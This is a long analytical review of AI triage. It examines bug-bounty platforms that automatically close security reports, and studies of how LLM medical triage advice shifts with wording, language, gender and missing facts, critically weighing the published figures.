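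*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) describes HackerOne's response to a surge of AI-assisted reports that began in February. Lee, who heads the company's triage operations, writes that the third quarter was its busiest ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier. From July, HackerOne let agents close clear spam, duplicate, "informative" and "not applicable" reports. It did this in stages, after the agents had proved more accurate than its baseline. By November they were processing close to half of all reports. HackerOne's *Hai Triage* page puts the proportion of invalid submissions at 60–80%, so that share is not alarming by itself.

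The definitions in this table come from Zheng and colleagues. The last column gives possible mistakes, not documented ones.

| Verdict | Meaning | How a real flaw could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Promotional, irrelevant to security or incomprehensible | The reporter's English is too hard to follow |
| Duplicate | Someone has already reported the issue | A vague report resembles an earlier one about a different flaw |
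| Informative | Useful, but no security action is needed | The reporter leaves out the consequence that makes the flaw matter |
| Not applicable | No valid, reproducible issue and no demonstrated effect on security | The steps are incomplete |

Automatically identifying duplicates is harder than it may look because reporters describe the same flaw very differently. Some write one sentence and others a long explanation, according to HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*. Software that ignores such differences to catch true duplicates may also ignore a difference that matters.

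Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these "less complex verdicts". He doesn't give an error rate or explain how HackerOne established which verdicts were correct. He also doesn't report how many closed reports HackerOne later reopened, or how many valid reports the agents closed. The comparison covers only cases that seemed clear-cut, and a report that describes a real flaw badly can seem clearly invalid.

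Lee's figure for speed has a similar limitation. HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October, but that count may leave out critical flaws that reporters made sound trivial.

The closures are also a change from what HackerOne had told customers. In earlier documentation for one of its AI features, HackerOne described the outputs as supporting signals, "not automated decisions", and promised that people would keep full control in all cases. In its update on responsible AI, HackerOne (2026) promises "human accountability for consequential decisions". A human can be accountable for a closure without having read the report, so automatic closure doesn't necessarily break that promise, but accountability alone is a weaker safeguard than having a person approve each outcome.

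### HackenProof's 70%

HackenProof, a bug-bounty platform used by many cryptocurrency projects, says that AI triages 70% of its submissions with no human involved and that it aims for 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). CoinLab's account includes no error rate. HackenProof's 70% may include reports that the AI accepted, so it isn't directly comparable with HackerOne's figure, which covers four kinds of rejection.

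An earlier service page, HackenProof's *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services*, offers customers triage by people, by an AI system called hBrain, or by both. It recommends using both, with analysts confirming every decision. If 70% of submissions are now processed without human involvement, either many customers have chosen the automatic version or the service has changed.

### What LLMs do with HackerOne reports

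Without error figures from the platforms, the most relevant evidence is Zheng and colleagues' experiment on public HackerOne reports, in which GPT-5 accepted most of the invalid ones. DeepSeek recognised more of the invalid reports (44%) but rejected 15% of the valid ones. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on past reports, recognised 43% of the invalid reports and rejected only 4% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy was 88%, barely better than the 86% that accepting every report would achieve.

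Some of the errors involved reports with very little text. One reporter noted only briefly that a demonstration video exposed a hacker's email address. GPT-5 couldn't watch the video and rejected the report, although it was valid.

GPT-5 got this report right when it was given similar past reports. For information disclosure, the most common category, the researchers built a library of past reports and sorted the invalid ones by the reason for rejection. For each new report, a program searched the library for up to three reports with a similarity score of at least 0.8 out of 1. GPT-5 then read the new report alongside these matches and the reasons any of them had been rejected. In a separate set-up, it also received the company's list of systems covered by its bounty.

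| What GPT-5 received | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report only | 87.2% | 29.3% | 78.1% |
| The report and the list of covered systems | 76.8% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| The report and similar past reports | 89.1% | 85.6% | 88.5% |
| The report, the list and similar past reports | 79.1% | 86.3% | 80.3% |

Giving GPT-5 past reports helped a great deal, but giving it the lists of covered systems made it reject more valid reports, whether or not it also had past reports. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the lists were too general to be useful. More information about a company's rules can therefore increase under-triage, even though many of the original errors came from not knowing those rules.

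In the case of the email address, the search found an earlier report, cited in the new one, that fully explained the problem. This method probably helps least with one-sentence reports of unusual flaws, where the missing context matters most, because they may have no close match.

The public reports also differ from an incoming queue in that most of them are valid. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 incoming reports are valid and that GPT-5, with similar past reports to consult, has the same error rates as in the table. It would close 632 reports, 33 of them valid. About 95% of its closures would be correct, but it would close 11% of the valid reports. HackerOne's agents may do much better, since they leave harder cases to analysts.

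### Reputation as evidence and as a barrier

HackerOne's system assigns reports to analysts based on the severity of the flaw, the skills needed and the reporter's record, which HackerOne calls "researcher signal". Lee says this helps the company prioritize a trusted researcher over "a newly created account backed solely by automated tooling". The company also uses the same data to look for promising newcomers. Customers can require a minimum record for submissions to their programmes, and since October they have had more control over these thresholds.

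Routing can make newcomers wait longer, and a threshold stops them from submitting at all. A wrong closure can make both problems worse. According to Zheng and colleagues, a resolved report adds 7 points to a reporter's reputation, an informative one changes nothing, a not-applicable one subtracts 5 points and a spam one subtracts 10. Someone whose first report of a real flaw is closed as spam may therefore find it harder to report a second.

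Zheng and colleagues investigated whether human reviewers favour reporters with high reputations, because these reporters tended to get better outcomes for similar reports. One example is clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real web page beneath a decoy so that visitors click on something they didn't intend to. A reporter with a reputation of 8,342 found this weakness in a Palo Alto Software application, and the company fixed it. A reporter with a reputation of 44 sent an almost identical demonstration for the website of Kubernetes, an open-source software project. Reviewers closed that report as informative because a hijacked click there could not change anything sensitive, and this difference between the sites is enough to explain the outcomes.

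The researchers then used the RoBERTa classifier to examine borderline cases. They split reporters at the median reputation and looked at reports the classifier had rejected. Human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from the higher-reputation group but only 31% from the lower-reputation group. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as leniency towards trusted reporters.

But their figures would be much the same if reviewers weren't especially lenient in borderline cases. The error rates they report imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of all reports from the higher-reputation group and 79% from the other. If the classifier had made mistakes at the lower-reputation group's rates in both groups, reviewers would have accepted 61% of the reports it rejected from the higher-reputation group, close to the observed 59%. The gap could therefore arise simply because experienced reporters submit more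 valid reports. Reviewers may still have been biased, since the 93% could include reports that they accepted because of who sent them.

In the same data, the classifier accepted 69% of the invalid reports from the higher-reputation group and 53% of those from the lower-reputation group. If it saw only the text of the reports, the higher-reputation group's invalid reports must have looked more like real findings, and hiding reporters' names from an AI triage system would not remove that advantage.

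A reporter's reputation is useful evidence of whether a report is valid, and it is reasonable to use it to decide what to check first when time is short. It is a poor reason to close a report, because nearly four in five reports from the lower-reputation group in this public sample were valid. Reputation becomes a bias when it outweighs better evidence, such as a working demonstration, or when reviewers treat having no record as having a bad one. A fair test for this bias would independently establish which flaws were real, then compare how often reviewers rejected real flaws from each group.

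### Missed bugs and the cost of checking

Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, worked on triage queues designed on the principle that a report of a real vulnerability should almost never be closed. Ellis (2026) still defends that principle in *Needle problem?*. A false alarm wastes an hour, but after a wrong rejection the flaw remains, its finder learns that reporting is not worth the effort, and the next person to find the flaw may prefer to exploit it.

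Missing a real flaw does far more harm than checking an invalid report, so even reports that are unlikely to be valid are worth checking. If missing a flaw did as much harm as wasting 100 hours, a one-hour check would be worthwhile whenever the report had more than a 1% chance of being valid. A triager using that threshold would not close a report merely because it was vague or clumsily written.

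Ellis also argues that a queue designed never to miss anything works only while plausible false reports are rare, because every plausible report gets the benefit of the doubt. Ellis cites figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue, where submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and fallen to 24%, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue didn't exist.

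By those figures, Microsoft gets about 2,400 reports a month with nothing to fix. Ruling them out takes at least 2,400 hours, or the full-time work of about 15 engineers. At a tenth of the volume, even the peak rate of 42% would have required about 420 hours. The workload can therefore become much heavier while the proportion of bad reports falls.

Microsoft can afford 15 engineers more easily than curl's small team could. An organisation that can't afford them can still miss bugs if it tries to check everything, because a report of a real flaw can sit unread behind hundreds of false ones. This is the best argument for automatic closure, but it also supports using AI to reduce the work of checking, so that an organisation could investigate more doubtful reports instead of closing them.

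Ellis calls restrictions on who may submit reports a "Band-Aid", acceptable for a short time but wrong as a lasting solution. Apple imposed a kind of restriction in August 2026, when it capped open bug-bounty reports after a flood of unvalidated AI findings, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. A cap blocks excess reports unread, so writing quality doesn't affect which ones get through, but it can delay a credible report as easily as a worthless one. Leaving the queue open also caused problems. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, blamed the flood for obscuring a real flaw.

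### Asking for the missing fact

Ellis would rather improve reports before they arrive, through education and better tools. Pearson, Russchen and Reddy explain in *Turning Incomplete Submissions into Actionable Intelligence* that HackerOne's Report Assistant tries to do this by checking scope, structure and completeness while someone is writing. A related tool helps researchers with language gaps. HackenProof checks reports for completeness when they arrive and asks the reporter for anything missing.

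A reporter might write, "i change number in link and see invoice of other company". This could be a serious leak, but an agent might close the report as not applicable because it doesn't demonstrate the flaw. An assistant could ask for the page's address, which account the reporter was using, and whether the invoice also opened without logging in. With those answers, an analyst could test the claim despite the rough English.

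An assistant that filled in the answers itself would be dangerous. In *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code*, pwnii (2026) warns that an unsupervised LLM can exaggerate a flaw's impact and invent details. The bug-bounty platform YesWeHack therefore built a plugin that looks for missing evidence and reviews a report before its author submits it. If an LLM invented a step in the invoice report, an analyst who followed it might miss the leak and reject a real flaw.

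These tools could reduce under-triage more directly than a fairer closing rule would, because they address incompleteness before it affects a decision. Whether they do is unknown, since Pearson and colleagues include customers' praise but no figures on how many reports improved or whether newcomers benefited as much as experienced reporters. The tools also can't help someone who doesn't use them or doesn't know the answer.

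### Who appeals and who gives up

If a reporter comments on a report that HackerOne has closed automatically, a person reviews it. The company that runs the bounty can also reopen any report. HackerOne offers mediation for disputes with human triagers. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* directs people to these procedures and says that GitLab's support staff will not override a triage decision.

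Commenting is easy, but the reporter must first notice the closure, believe it was wrong and be willing to argue. A newcomer may assume that the closure was correct. Someone who struggled to write the report in English may not want to write a second explanation. The people whose reports are hardest to understand may well be the least likely to contest a closure. These are guesses, since neither platform has published figures on who appeals.

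This could also affect how the agents improve. Lee says feedback from researchers who disagreed with decisions has been one of the biggest reasons accuracy has improved. Suppose the agents wrongly close 100 valid reports, and 40 of the reporters object and win. HackerOne can learn from those 40 mistakes, but the other 60 will look like correct closures unless it checks a sample of closed reports itself.

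Submission requirements may stop other people from reporting at all. HackerOne now requires identity verification before anyone can submit to a programme that pays rewards. This makes it harder to flood the platform from new accounts, but it may deter someone who wants to remain anonymous or lacks suitable documents. Programmes that don't pay for reports remain open to everyone. CoinLab relays a report by the news site Cointelegraph that Firedancer, a cryptocurrency software project, makes reporters give up one SOL, a cryptocurrency unit worth about $71 at the time, for each bounty claim. That could discourage someone with one real but uncertain finding.

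There appears to be no public, confirmed case of HackerOne's or HackenProof's agents closing a valid report. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because HackerOne's automatic closures began only in July, many reports stay confidential, and a reporter who accepts a wrong closure has no reason to publicise it. The mistake may become apparent only if someone else reports or exploits the same flaw.

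## Typos, slang and hedging in patient messages

Feng and colleagues restructured four bug reports, but nobody else seems to have reworded real security reports to see whether an AI system would treat them differently. Researchers have done this with patients' messages. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) gave four LLMs each message in its original form and in nine altered versions.

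Sixty-one of the messages came from OncQA, a set of fictional cancer patients whose records GPT-4 wrote, and 147 came from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions. The researchers left out conditions that depend on gender, such as prostate cancer. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results describe older systems.

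Each model wrote three free-text replies to each version of the patient's message. The smaller Llama model then extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

### One message in ten versions

One of the fictional patients is a 51-year-old woman with melanoma who started two immunotherapy drugs a month ago. She writes, "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs", and asks whether the treatment could be the cause.

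| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Uncertain | "I think I've developed a rash"; the message ends "I'm not sure" |
| Colourful | "Oh god, I've developed a rash" |
| Typos | Stray letters at 3% of positions, as in "the pastV feWw days" |
| Exclamation marks | Replace full stops |
| White space | Extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions |
| Lower case | No capital letters |
| Upper case | All capital letters |
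| Gender swapped | The record describes a man |
| Gender removed | The record describes an "individual" |

Llama wrote the versions that changed tone or gender, and simple text-replacement rules produced the other five. To keep the clinical facts constant, the researchers left diagnoses and medication lists unchanged and checked the rewritten messages by hand. The colourful versions were 10 to 15% longer than the originals, and the uncertain ones about 5%.

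### What the 7 to 9% measures

The best-known result is a shift of 7 to 9 percentage points in advice about managing at home. The figures in the paper's table include changes in either direction, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the result as an increase in self-management suggestions.

LLMs often give different answers to the same question, so the researchers measured how often the advice changed when they resubmitted the original message, and subtracted that rate from the rate for reworded messages. Rewording added 7.3 percentage points on average. Changes towards self-management rose by 4.6 points, and those that were wrong according to clinicians' answers rose by 4.1 points. The clinicians' answers covered 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit posts.

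| Version | Any change in self-management advice | Change towards self-management | Change away from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| White space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
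| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

All figures are percentage points above the rate for resubmitted originals.

If all changes rose by 7.3 points and changes towards self-management rose by 4.6, then changes in the opposite direction must have risen by nearly 3, leaving a net drift towards self-management of just under 2 points. This estimate is uncertain because the paper's averages don't match the plain averages of its nine rows, which are 7.7 and 3.8 and imply no net drift.

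The evidence for under-triage is better on visits. There, changes of any kind rose by 2.8 points, but changes away from a visit rose by 3.8, so changes towards a visit must have become rarer. The net drift away from visits was nearly 5 points. (This arithmetic assumes that both rates are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest.)

Typos featured prominently in the press coverage but had one of the weakest effects. They moved advice towards self-management by 1.0 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Putting the message in lower case moved it by 5.2 points. This is clearer evidence that the models responded to form, because lower case doesn't change any words.

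Gourabathina and colleagues also report that overall accuracy did not change, so better answers elsewhere must have offset the new under-triage errors. A further check, with random sampling turned off, is hard to interpret because they write that 24% of recommendations changed and treat the baseline as zero, but their table gives 24% as the baseline.

### Women, men and conversations

For most of the nine perturbations, women were more likely than men to lose a recommendation to see a clinician, including when they needed one. When messages contained extra white space, the models made about 7% more errors for women. Self-management advice often changed more for men, but a larger share of women were wrongly told to stay at home.

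The women and men in the sample had different illnesses, which may explain part of these gaps. Swapping the gender in a message controls for that, and it changed the advice. But the published average combines swaps in both directions, so it can't show which gender received less care.

The researchers also removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it. No model was right more than 60% of the time, yet their advice still differed between patients they guessed were women and those they guessed were men. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any cancer patient it guessed was a woman. The guess may have affected GPT-4's advice, or GPT-4 may have been more likely to guess "male" when a case sounded serious.

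To test conversations, the researchers used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions, and asked the models for a diagnosis instead of advice on care. The models received each case as a written description, a single exchange with a simulated patient, a longer conversation or a summary of that conversation. The researchers left out the uncertain and colourful versions because clinicians had written the cases.

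| Format | Average fall in diagnostic accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Written description | 7.5 |
| Single exchange | 6.9 |
| Longer conversation | 7.6 |
| Summary | 7.2 |

Accuracy fell just as much without conversation as with it, contrary to the paper's conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. Overall accuracy held steady on the patient messages, but that difference could equally come from the different task or cases. Some of the changed diagnoses may also have been reasonable, because many illnesses are more common in one sex and swapping a patient's gender can change which diagnosis is most likely.

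### When a change of tone changes the facts

A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" may really be unsure whether it is a rash. As in bug reports, hedging can indicate how strong the evidence is.

The problem is clearer in a second dataset from the same research group, built to compare models with people (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *The MedPerturb Dataset*). In one message, a woman on chemotherapy feels "really lightheaded" and almost passed out when she got up. In the uncertain version, she feels only "sort of lightheaded", thinks she "might have almost passed out", and suggests it could be nothing and some water might help. In the colourful version, she is "seriously worried" and asks whether she should go to the emergency room.

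A nurse could reasonably respond to these three messages differently. The uncertain version casts doubt on the near-faint and adds a harmless explanation, while the colourful one adds a question about emergency care. These rewrites were also much more extensive than those in the first study. The uncertain versions of Reddit posts were more than 60% longer than the originals.

*BayesBench* (2026) simulates patients whose anxious or dismissive style is unrelated to how urgent their symptoms are. A model has to work out the style to judge the urgency, and models could infer the style from the messages. This design implies that a good triage system should notice tone and allow for it, which is more demanding than giving the same answer to every version of a message.

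A changed answer is also not always a mistake. If a model wrongly tells a patient to stay at home and a reworded message gets them an appointment, the change is an improvement. Counting changed answers therefore measures instability, but showing harm requires comparing the answers with a sound reference label.

### Whether clinicians respond to wording too

For MedPerturb, 36 medical students answered the same three care questions as four LLMs. Three students read each of the 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of the same case. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that the students' decisions varied less than the models' when gender or style changed.

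Their measure, mutual information, doesn't establish this. It measures how much the decision on one version of a message helps predict the decision on another. A model that answers "no" to self-management for both versions of all 100 messages never changes its answer, but its mutual information is zero because a constant answer carries no information. A student who says yes to half the messages and changes one answer in ten, as often from yes to no as from no to yes, scores 0.53 bits. The real models were close to the first case, since they almost never recommended self-management.

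Other results in the paper suggest that the students did respond to wording. The majority view among students about self-management matched the majority view among models for only 38% of the original cancer messages, but for 94% of the colourful versions. Most of the models had hardly recommended self-management for the original messages, so the students must have been mainly responsible for the change, going from recommending it for most of these patients to recommending it for almost none.

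The students recommended self-management over 30% more often when they read an LLM's summary of a simulated consultation instead of the original case, while the models' advice hardly changed. A hospital that keeps a person in charge but gives them only a summary could therefore introduce a new source of under-triage.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They recruited ten doctors with an average of 12 years' experience. Three doctors assessed each original message, and their majority answer became the reference label. GPT-4o matched this label on 91.7% of the original messages, and individual doctors matched it on 90.5%. Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, never lost more than 3.6 points, but it was the least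 accurate of the five models on the original messages.

Because a rewrite might have altered the facts, the researchers then kept only the cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions. Averaged over four changes of gender and tone, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13.0. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but largely because of how the researchers selected the cases. The models' losses are more informative because the rewording had not changed the doctors' majority recommendation in these cases.

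This time, most of the models recommended more unnecessary care than the doctors did, and rewording often made this worse, whereas the 2025 study found drift towards less care. The two studies used different models and different rewrites, and nobody has tested which difference explains the opposite results. Together, they are good evidence that wording can change a model's advice, but weak evidence that informal or emotional messages generally lead to under-triage. *Sense and Sensitivity* appeared in September 2026 but tested models that were already old, so it doesn't show how the newest ones behave.

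### Misspellings, dialect and second languages

The first study used typos and stray spaces to represent patients with limited English. Real second-language writing differs because someone may choose the wrong word, leave out a tense or translate an expression literally. Any of these can make a symptom ambiguous in a way that a typo like "feWw" does not.

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues ran a broader test of damaged text in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (*JMIR AI*, 2026). They added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike ("heel" for "heal"), or deleted words, each at three levels of severity. They then tested a GPT model, a Llama model and the older biomedical model BlueBERT on three tasks, none of them triage: classifying the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about medical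 notes.

Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results, and fell by more than half in 15. Deleting words did the most damage, lowering performance by at least 5% in 16 of 24 comparisons, compared with 9 for typos and 7 for sound-alike words. This suggests that missing information is a bigger problem for these models than bad spelling.

Some of the improvements are less encouraging than they look. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the reference label "digestive system disease". The model classified the intact text as "neoplasm" (a tumour), which was medically sensible, but switched to the expected answer when errors obscured the words "carcinoma" or "cancer". The errors only helped the model match a debatable label.

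No published triage experiment appears to test English dialects, or to compare messages by people writing in English as a second language with fluent versions of the same messages. The closest evidence is *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), in which an LLM retold 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices and twelve open models then answered the exam questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with a clinician's voice, 54.6% with the voice of a patient under financial strain, and 53.1% with that of a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors.

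In one case, the clinical version of a dementia patient's history included "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. When the patient instead said, in the third voice, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", 8 of the 11 chose a form of dementia known for causing hallucinations.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details, such as home remedies. Length and added content did not explain the gap, which was still 6.8 points in 84 cases where the retelling happened to include the whole original text. But the clinical versions were in the third person and the patients' versions in the first, and the LLM had generated the patients' versions with a more random setting, so Singh and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to voice. Three medically qualified reviewers also found the patients' versions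 less realistic, so the results may not apply to any real community.

*Script Gap* (2025) tested LLM triage on real messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation, comparing Indian languages written in their native scripts with the same languages in Roman letters, which many people use on their phones. It estimates that the performance gap between scripts could cause nearly 2 million excess triage errors.

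### Possible causes

Gourabathina told MIT News that medical training data is usually "cleaned and structured" and doesn't reflect how patients write. This is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it by training two otherwise identical models on tidy and untidy text. Results from existing medical models are mixed. MedGemma-27B was among the steadiest in the 2026 comparison with doctors, while a much smaller MedGemma had the second-largest gap between voices among the twelve models Singh and colleagues tested.

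Singh and colleagues did test remedies. Telling the models to ignore the patient's voice removed only 14% of the gap. Having each model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note, then answer from the note alone, cut the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. (These averages exclude one model that couldn't follow the instructions.) This improvement is indirect evidence that the models often had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it to an unfamiliar form of writing. Much of the remaining gap came from facts the rewrites left out.

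Rewriting would be risky in a clinic, though. About a third of the notes based on patients' versions included an age the patient had not stated, and between a fifth and a third included an invented vital sign, test result or dose. A triage nurse would need to see the original message as well.

Models may also infer things about the writer. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same description of headache, blurred vision and nausea in six languages, 30 times each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs but in none of the Japanese or Hindi runs, even though it rated the symptoms almost equally severe in every language. Translating the Japanese prompt back into English restored roughly the English rate, so meaning lost in translation is an unlikely cause.

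Wong's explanation is that the model infers a country from the language. When the English prompt mentioned Tokyo, the emergency-room rate fell from 30% (nine runs) to 6.7% (two runs). Adding a US location to prompts in other languages raised the rate by as much as 76.7 percentage points. This is far more than needed to match the English prompt, so mentioning a location must do more than correct a wrong guess about the country. Advice can reasonably depend on where a patient lives, since health systems differ, but a Japanese speaker in Chicago needs advice that suits Chicago. The experiment covered only one set of symptoms.

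Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the excess care in *Sense and Sensitivity* may have another cause, which is that developers train models to be broadly helpful and harmless without teaching them to weigh the downsides of unnecessary treatment. They did not test this, and general caution alone would not explain why the advice changes when only the wording does.

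## Patients and staff who leave out facts

Patients choose which facts to mention as well as how to word them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which ordinary people chose what to tell a chatbot. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented scenarios each, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

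The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with participants |
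|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models alone. In every group they named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

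### Where the information was lost

The loss in the table falls roughly into two parts. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69% of their conversations with participants. Facts that participants left out can explain at most this 26-point drop, and misread messages or narrow questions may account for some of it. The second drop, of more than 34 points, occurred because many participants did not include a relevant condition in their final answer even though the model had mentioned it.

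Participants were only partly responsible for that second drop. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues traced only the conditions in this way, and responsibility may be divided differently for errors about the level of care.

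The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked, and nine never did. With so few transcripts, the true share of people who leave out information and never add it could be from about one in six to one in two.

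The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

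Participants had every relevant fact on the screen, mixed with irrelevant ones, so they had either overlooked the facts they left out or judged them unimportant, though one seems to have withheld facts on purpose to test the model. Real patients may also not know a fact, or may be too ill or frightened to describe it well. But someone in real pain may describe it more fully than a paid volunteer would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions.

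### Emergency conversations in South Korea

In a hospital, a transcript may lack a fact because the staff already know it and have no reason to say it aloud. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, gave LLMs the transcripts of 1,057 real conversations between patients and triage nurses at three hospitals. The models received vital signs, such as heart rate or temperature, only if someone had mentioned them. The study excluded patients in the two most urgent of the five Korean triage levels, and the models had to separate level 3, which counted as urgent, from levels 4 and 5.

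The nurses' decisions served as reference labels. When emergency doctors reassessed 50 cases, they agreed with the nurses on 46 and thought the other four patients should have had a more urgent level.

| Model, with a basic prompt | Accuracy | Urgent patients recognised | Non-urgent patients recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 90.9% | 23.3% |
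| GPT-4.1 | 70.6% | 81.3% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.7% | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.4% | 39.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.9% | 11.4% | 66.6% |

Since 72% of the patients were urgent, calling every patient urgent would have been as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro and more accurate than every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash under-triaged nearly a third of the urgent patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro over-triaged more than three-quarters of the non-urgent ones.

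To look for shared weaknesses, the researchers read the 62 cases in which the three most accurate models all gave the same wrong answer. The models under-triaged the patient in 36 of these, though the researchers thought the nurse had been wrong in three of those. An outpatient clinic or another hospital had referred 12 of the remaining 33 patients. Another doctor had been worried enough to send them, but the conversation did not include the reason. Some other patients had played down their symptoms.

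The other 26 cases were over-triage, and one of those was a nurse's mistake. In 13 cases, the patient had a minor injury and the conversation mentioned pain or bleeding. The models also treated even mild head injuries and small nosebleeds as urgent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to certain words. That fits the cases, but the researchers did not remove the words to see whether the answers changed. The 62 cases are also a selected group, so their proportions don't describe the models' errors as a whole.

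### What a Greek hospital did not record

A much larger study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), gave seven LLMs written notes instead of conversations. It compared their triage decisions with those of 25 emergency doctors for 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The doctors used the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

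The models chose exactly the same level as the doctor in between 34.2% of cases (Grok) and 59.4% (DeepSeek). The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. DeepSeek scored 0.467, Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402. GPT-5 was lower, at 0.258 in its Thinking mode and 0.176 in its faster Instant mode. (The study's abstract gives Claude the same score as DeepSeek, but its detailed results do not.)

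All seven models over-triaged on average, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level. But a model can over-triage on average and still seriously under-triage some patients. The researchers also asked the models which patients needed admission to hospital, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of those the doctors had admitted.

The models received the patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness that the doctor had written down. The doctors could see and examine every patient and take measurements without recording them. Nedos and colleagues suggest that these gaps in the records worsened the models' performance, but they did not compare cases with and without recorded vital signs. The gaps occurred mainly among patients who clearly had minor problems, which suggests that they explain only some of the disagreement.

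The two hospital studies show that missing information can suggest either mild or serious illness. In Thessaloniki, missing vital signs usually meant that the doctor thought the patient looked well. In the Korean transcripts, a missing reason for referral often meant that the patient was sicker than they sounded. A model given only the text cannot distinguish these cases unless someone explains how the staff keep their records.

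### Three ways to handle a missing fact

Suppose a 45-year-old tells a triage system, "cough and fever for three days, now a bit out of breath on the stairs". This patient doesn't need immediate life-saving treatment and isn't confused or in severe pain, but will probably need a blood test and a chest X-ray. Under the ESI rules given to the models in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), needing two or more such resources makes the patient level 3. The patient moves up to level 2 if their heart rate is above 100, they take more than 20 breaths a minute, or their blood oxygen is below 92%.

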